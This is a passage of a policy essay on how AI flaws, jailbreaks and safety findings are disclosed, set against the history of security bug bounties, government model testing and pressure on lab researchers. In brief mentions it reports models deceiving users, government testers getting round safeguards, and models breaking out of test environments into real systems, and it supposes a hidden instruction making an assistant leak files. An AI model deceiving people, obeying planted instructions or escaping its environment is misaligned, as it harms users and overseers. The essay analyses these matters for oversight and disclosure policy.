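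The study covers what companies wrote, which may differ from how they handle reports. It used public sources, so it could miss invitation-only programmes, which can have the strictest secrecy terms. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first "universal jailbreak" that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. There was good reason to keep a working prompt secret, because it might help someone make a weapon. But the agreement also covered the fact that a safeguard had failed, and it is possible to disclose that without revealing the prompt.

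OpenAI's general bounty, which opened on Bugcrowd in 2023, was less restrictive. Finders had to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised its release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. The programme did not pay for jailbreaks, and OpenAI took reports about harmful model behaviour through a separate form.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

In March 2025 Longpre and colleagues published a broader plan, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for a standard form for AI flaw reports, with rules for researchers; disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and offer a safe harbour; and a system for passing reports to everyone a flaw affects. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on its competitors' models too, so telling only one vendor leaves the others exposed. The reporting system addresses this problem, which was rarer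 in ordinary software.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting form that puts part of this plan into practice. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI companies, security bodies and AI incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 questions on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one run by the non-profit MITRE. OpenAI's Bugcrowd programme for vulnerabilities had a route to public disclosure, but its form for reporting harmful content did not.

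That count probably makes publication look easier than it is, since a company can allow disclosure in principle but still require its permission in each case, as most programmes on HackerOne and Bugcrowd do. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know these channels existed, and some flaws ended up on social media instead.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including nine staff of AI developers. People who report flaws wanted a form with few questions, while companies that receive reports wanted enough detail to sort them quickly. FLARE-AI compromises by asking six required questions and then showing others that depend on the answers. It accepts any flaw, including harmful behaviour that a bounty would reject, and prepares one report that the finder can send to several companies, coordinators and databases. The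 finder can also download the report without storing it on the system.

The form includes guidance on child sexual abuse material, and only one of the 12 other systems included any. Possessing such material can be a crime whatever the intent, so a researcher who shows that a model produces it may break the law by saving the output as evidence.

FLARE-AI makes it easier to report AI flaws to the right people, and it weakens a company's ability to suppress a report that its competitors have also received. But it does not publish reports, and it cannot require companies to respond or to offer a safe harbour. Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it, which should make them more willing to accept its reports but less likely to accept a scheme with fixed publication dates. Staff of the CERT Coordination Center, which issued the vague xterm advisory more than 30 years earlier,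 also took part. CERT eventually gave vendors a deadline, but labs have not agreed to an equivalent for AI flaws.

### Government testing

Government testers sometimes see a model before the public does, and governments have published some of their findings. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. It then tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, and the two institutes published a report on each model within weeks of its release. Anthropic's cooperation did not keep an unflattering result out of the Claude report, in which the American testers said that in most cases they had got round the safeguards they tested.

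No law required those reports. In a statement of its approach, also from 2024, the British institute said it would publish only selected results and would hold back proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It also kept the details of its methods confidential so that companies could not train models to pass its tests. That is sensible for tests that will be used again, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests were any good.

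The United States has since become more secretive about how its testing works. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reported in October that the government had more power in practice. The Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

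By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported. The government may have good reasons to hide some test results, for example if a model gave useful help with a weapon, but it is less clear why the procedure itself must be secret. American agencies usually keep their decisions about whether to tell a vendor about a flaw secret, but in 2017 the White House published the rules for making those decisions. Without published rules for testing AI models, the public cannot tell whether officials who ask a company to limit a release are acting on a test result. A researcher inside government also has no published standard to cite if officials ignore a test result.

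## What the security history predicts for AI safety research, and where the comparison fails

Years before any lab let in embedded evaluators, AI researchers were urging developers to copy the security industry. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), whose 59 contributors included OpenAI staff, looked for ways developers could back up their safety claims instead of just publishing principles. It recommended that labs run red team exercises, share accounts of incidents and try out "bias and safety bounties", which would pay outsiders who found unfair or dangerous behaviour in a system. It also recommended a task force to work out how to run outside audits and who should pay for them.

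They presented the bounty partly as a way for people to report problems to the company "rather than exposing the bugs publicly or selling the bugs to others", although they accepted in a footnote that going public was sometimes right. They also warned that the analogy with security was imperfect, because many security researchers gave a vendor a limited time to respond before publishing a zero-day, and AI had no comparable norm.

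*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, *Science*, 2021) credits bounties and responsible disclosure with ending the hostility between vendors and outside researchers and making systems more secure. In the paper's account, a company gets a period to fix a flaw before the public learns of it. But many bounty programmes let the vendor refuse publication indefinitely, so an AI lab that copied their terms would be more secretive than the paper describes.

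Hall and colleagues wanted the AI field to adopt security's practices of inviting many people to look for flaws, disclosing flaws in stages that end in publication, and protecting researchers who report them ethically. They compared the labs' restrictive terms of service to barriers that security researchers once faced. As they noted, those barriers eventually led to today's disclosure processes, but vendors wrote many of those processes.

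These proposals deal mainly with finding and fixing more flaws, and less with how payment affects the people who find them. Avin and colleagues did want auditors to have strong incentives to report accurately and protection when they raised concerns. The security history suggests what to expect from each kind of payment.

### Jobs and criticism of employers

Going by the security history, safety researchers who depend on a lab for their salary, shares or next job will probably criticise its specific decisions in public less often than equally well-informed people who do not. The employer need not ask for silence, as Dan Geer suspected at @stake. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes how a job can also limit what researchers study. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data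 on children using its virtual reality headsets. If they are right, some unwelcome findings were never made because the data was not collected. The employees also said Meta had deleted evidence of harm, and Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

The best evidence against the prediction comes from Anthropic. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic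 had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

A prediction that jobs silence people would have been wrong here. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, and he described a problem that no lab has solved, without blaming a particular decision by his managers. Coxon did blame the companies as he left.

Six weeks earlier Coxon had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by lab employees asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Senior executives signed it too, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, so the company's staff probably risked little by adding their names. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, or 24%, stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list from the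 day of publication (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked the labs themselves to stop banning criticism, and six of its 13 signatories, or 46%, withheld their names, The Hill reported. The difference fits the prediction, but 13 people are too few to prove much, and some of them had already left their jobs.

Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees also urged their companies, in an open letter, to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating a deal with looser limits at the time. The letter is clearer evidence against the prediction than "Pacing the Frontier" because the signatories objected to something their managers might have been about to do. But a thousand people are harder to punish than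 one, and the letter concerned a contract rather than a lab's safety research.

The harshest criticism of named companies has often come from people as they resigned. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported a similar round of public departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in February. These people may have kept quiet until they left because of their jobs, or they may have spoken and left at about the same time because they had just changed their minds.

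A better test would compare what current staff, former staff and outside experts published about one document, such as the Anthropic risk report that METR called "far from adequate". The prediction would be wrong if current staff at several labs regularly criticised their own lab's releases or safety tests under their own names, as sharply as outsiders did, and kept their jobs.

### Bounties and permission to publish

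If a lab offers outside researchers money and protection from lawsuits, many of them will probably accept terms that let the lab decide whether they may publish. Bounty hunters accepted such terms for ordinary software, and they ranked money well above the right to disclose.

Labs have rarely made this offer for the flaws that matter most to safety. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biological and chemical jailbreaks required a non-disclosure agreement, as the prediction would suggest. But Piao and colleagues found that most vendors whose policies mention jailbreaks refuse reports of them, and Longpre and colleagues write that many people post jailbreaks on social media, "sometimes irresponsibly". Jailbreak disclosure today is more like Bugtraq in 1993 than HackerOne now, so the prediction is mostly about the future.

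Secrecy terms could do more harm in AI than they did in software, because a finder who agrees to keep a flaw secret for one lab might be unable to warn competitors whose models share it. Longpre and colleagues found that the companies' reporting channels already have different rules on what a finder may share with other organisations.

Labs could also offer bounties that require publication. Brundage and colleagues suggested paying for some findings even when no fix exists, because accurate documentation is useful to the people who rely on a system. The prediction would fail if a frontier lab paid for reports of jailbreaks or dangerous behaviour, promised not to sue, and published the reports by a set date, as Chrome does for its bugs, and other labs then did the same. It would also be weakened if researchers published as many attacks on a lab's models after the lab opened a programme with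 secrecy terms as they had before, though any count would have to allow for models becoming harder to attack over the same period.

### Government buyers

If governments start buying ways to subvert AI models, the people who find the most effective methods will probably stop publishing them. For example, if a hidden instruction could make a foreign ministry's AI assistant send its files to a stranger, a spy agency would want to keep that secret from the model's developer, who could then fix the flaw. Spy agencies want to keep iPhone exploits secret from Apple for the same reason.

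Public evidence of such purchases is scarce, but that would also be true if the market were well hidden. Governments have shown they can pressure labs as customers. TechRadar reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about how the military could use the models, not who could publish research. The secrecy around American testing of new models is closer to the prediction, but the government is not buying flaws through that testing.

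The market for attacks on AI models may be smaller than the one for phone exploits. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, notes in *AISN #78* that developers can patch jailbreaks in closed models as people discover them but have little control over open models. A technique for attacking a closed model might therefore stop working within days. A technique for attacking an open model could keep working after everyone knew about it, so a buyer would gain less by paying for silence, although users could still respond by adding filters or switching to another model.

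Research on dangerous abilities might become secret even without a market for it, because officials fear that others would use the results. Nobody can count secret findings, so any test of the prediction has to rely on what public bodies release. It would count against the prediction if the British and American testing institutes received more money for sensitive work and still published its results and methods at least as often as they do now. It would also count against it if an agency paid researchers to attack AI models and let them publish, as DARPA did with Charlie Miller's work on cars.

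### Fixed rules under corporate pay

Google's Project Zero suggests a more hopeful prediction. If a lab publishes a rule for when findings come out and who can make exceptions, unflattering findings should appear on time even though the lab pays for the work, because a manager who wants a delay has to break a public promise.

No frontier lab has a fixed date for publishing flaws in its own models, so the evidence comes from partial versions of such a deadline. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it released. A company can refuse permission each time, and the public may never learn what it withheld.

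METR's later agreement with Anthropic, under which the company gave up its veto, was more like a fixed rule. As predicted, it protected METR's conclusions, but it did much less to protect the evidence behind them, which Anthropic could still redact. One agreement is not enough to establish the pattern.

Labs have also disclosed damaging facts about themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. These announcements are only weak evidence that labs do not need rules, because the intrusions affected other organisations and would probably have become public anyway.

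The shorter deadlines Anthropic has set for flaws its models find in other people's software will be an early test. If Anthropic makes exceptions far more often than Project Zero has, especially for partners or customers, then a published rule restrains a company less than Project Zero's record suggests. The prediction would also fail if labs without a rule disclosed bad news as fully and quickly as labs with one.

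### Flaws without a patch

The predictions assume that a flaw in an AI model resembles a flaw in a program. A vendor can often fix a program by changing a few lines of code, and whoever found the flaw can publish it once users have the new version. But a flaw such as a model's tendency to deceive its users comes from its training. More training may make the deception rarer, but the lab may be unable to show that it has gone.

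Hall and colleagues cite Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity, the effort to prevent outbreaks and biological attacks, might be a better comparison, mainly because its vulnerabilities are also hard to fix. Marks was drawing on Jeff Kaufman's discussion of how norms differ between biosecurity and computer security. On that comparison, AI safety would be more of a government responsibility, which would give more weight to the prediction about governments and secrecy.

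When a problem has no fix, the case for secrecy depends on the finding. There is a case for keeping the working details of an unstoppable jailbreak secret for a long time. There is much less reason to make a researcher wait before telling people that a model tends to deceive them. If a lab applied the software rule of waiting for a fix to both findings, it could keep the deception finding private indefinitely while it looked for a remedy.

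Deciding whom to tell about a flaw is also harder in AI than in software. Hall and colleagues give the example of a model that reveals some of its training data. The finder might need to inform the lab, the owner of the data and the people the data describe, and their interests may conflict. With more parties involved, it is harder to agree on a disclosure date and to keep the flaw secret until then. Both problems strengthen the case for an independent coordinator, a role that CERT has long played in software.

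### Access and the small number of labs

Outsiders can test a closed model only through an account that the lab can shut down. For deeper access, such as to records of how people use the model, they also need an agreement with the lab. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically involve highly constrained access and require the company's approval before publication. Social media companies gave researchers extensive access to data in the mid-2010s and later cut much of it back, and AI labs could do the same.

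This difference strengthens the predictions about jobs and bounties, because labs can refuse access as well as money. It also makes a Project Zero for AI less plausible. Google's researchers could examine Apple's and Microsoft's products without permission, whereas a lab that wanted to publish flaws in its rivals' models would have to test them under the rivals' terms of service.

The small number of frontier labs probably also makes their staff more careful about embarrassing an employer. Dan Geer had another job within months of leaving @stake, in an industry with many employers. A researcher who studies the most capable models inside a lab has only a few places to work, and a reputation for embarrassing one lab may follow them to the next. Outside researchers who hope to join a lab have the same reason for caution.

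Only a few companies would need to agree to a common disclosure rule for AI, whereas thousands would need to agree to one for all software. Avin and colleagues warn that cooperation between AI developers can raise antitrust concerns. They think a government could avoid the problem by mandating a standard, or companies could avoid it by developing a voluntary one in an open process.

### Mission

Many people chose AI safety because they think AI could cause a catastrophe, so they should be harder to buy than a bounty hunter who ranks money first. This may explain why Hubinger wrote so frankly, and why Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to give up his shares to stay free to criticise OpenAI. Their sense of urgency also makes them publish quickly. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the field has built its own system of training, funding and self-publication outside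 academic journals. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, said there that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel they "can't be standing around writing".

A sense of mission can also keep people quiet. Coxon said that researchers at the labs see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Someone who believes this might hold back criticism to avoid damaging the more careful lab, or to keep enough influence to change it from within. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this sincere silence from silence bought with shares. So mission weakens the prediction about jobs less than it first appears to, and it makes the mechanism behind that prediction much harder to test.

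The early hackers also had a mission. Many believed that publishing flaws made everyone safer, so loyalty to that mission meant disclosure. AI safety researchers agree less about what their mission requires, because some think publishing certain results would speed up the development they fear.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Security researchers have argued for decades that tools with harmful uses, such as anonymous browsing, should still be public because they protect far more people than they endanger. Hall and colleagues see some parallel with fears about AI misuse. But some people are also wary of openness because they fear that AI threatens human existence, and Hall and colleagues say this fear has no equivalent in security.

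The Center for AI Safety gives an example of why publication might do more harm in AI than in security. If someone used a model to release a deadly pathogen, defenders could use an advanced model to help develop a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready. After the Slammer worm, by contrast, administrators could install a patch that already existed. A different risk is that people may game the measures developers use to train and judge models once those measures are published. Hall and colleagues could not think of a good parallel in security for a system that becomes less useful once everyone knows its details.

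All of this pushes towards more secrecy, some of it justified. It also makes abuse harder to detect, because a lab can cite danger when it withholds a finding that is only embarrassing, and nobody outside can check. Anthropic cited both safety and competition as reasons for its November redactions. Bounty vendors seldom had such a good excuse for staying silent after a patch. Publication in AI may therefore fall for reasons that have little to do with money, so a drop would not by itself confirm the prediction that jobs and bounties reduce it.

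### The case for lab money and access

Some people would reject the worry behind these predictions because they think labs produce better safety research than anyone else can. Labs have the models, the computing power and many of the best researchers. Strauss and colleagues counted generative AI papers of all kinds, splitting credit for joint work between institutions. Five companies published 1,527 papers, which drew 119,845 citations, or about 78 each, while six leading universities published 3,578 papers, which drew 78,858 citations, or about 22 each.

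Citations measure attention better than quality, so the stronger argument for access is that some problems are visible only from inside a lab. METR could read models' chains of thought at four companies because the companies allowed it. It also learned from Anthropic's internal documents that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. An evaluator that refused all dealings with labs would have kept its independence but seen neither the chains of thought nor the documents.

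The case that money affects researchers' independence is weaker than the case that access does. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views already suit it and then leaves them alone. The researchers stay honest and nobody tells them what to write, but the field moves in the company's direction because their work gets more resources. Tobacco and soft drink companies have influenced research in this way. There is no comparable evidence about AI safety grants, and it would be hard to get, since a lab may be funding the people it thinks are best. But researchers can't conclude that funding had no effect just because they never felt pressure from a funder.

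One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* argued that companies that want rigorous research should be "more academic" and go beyond internal product tests. In practice, this would mean keeping the access but changing its conditions, as METR has roughly tried to do.

Researchers who have downloaded an open-weight model can examine it, alter it and publish what they find, and the developer cannot stop their testing by closing an account. This restores much of the freedom that Michael Lynn had with Cisco's router. The predictions about bounties and access are therefore weaker for open-weight models.

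But a study of an open model cannot establish how a different, closed model behaves, how a lab monitors its own systems, or how it decides when to release them. Outsiders also depend on companies continuing to publish weights. The lack of control over these models makes them useful to independent researchers but worries the Center for AI Safety, which thinks attackers generally have the advantage. In the summer of 2026 an open letter defended open-weight models, and Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed it. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. If a government restricted open weights for safety reasons, researchers outside the labs would lose the models they can study without asking anyone.
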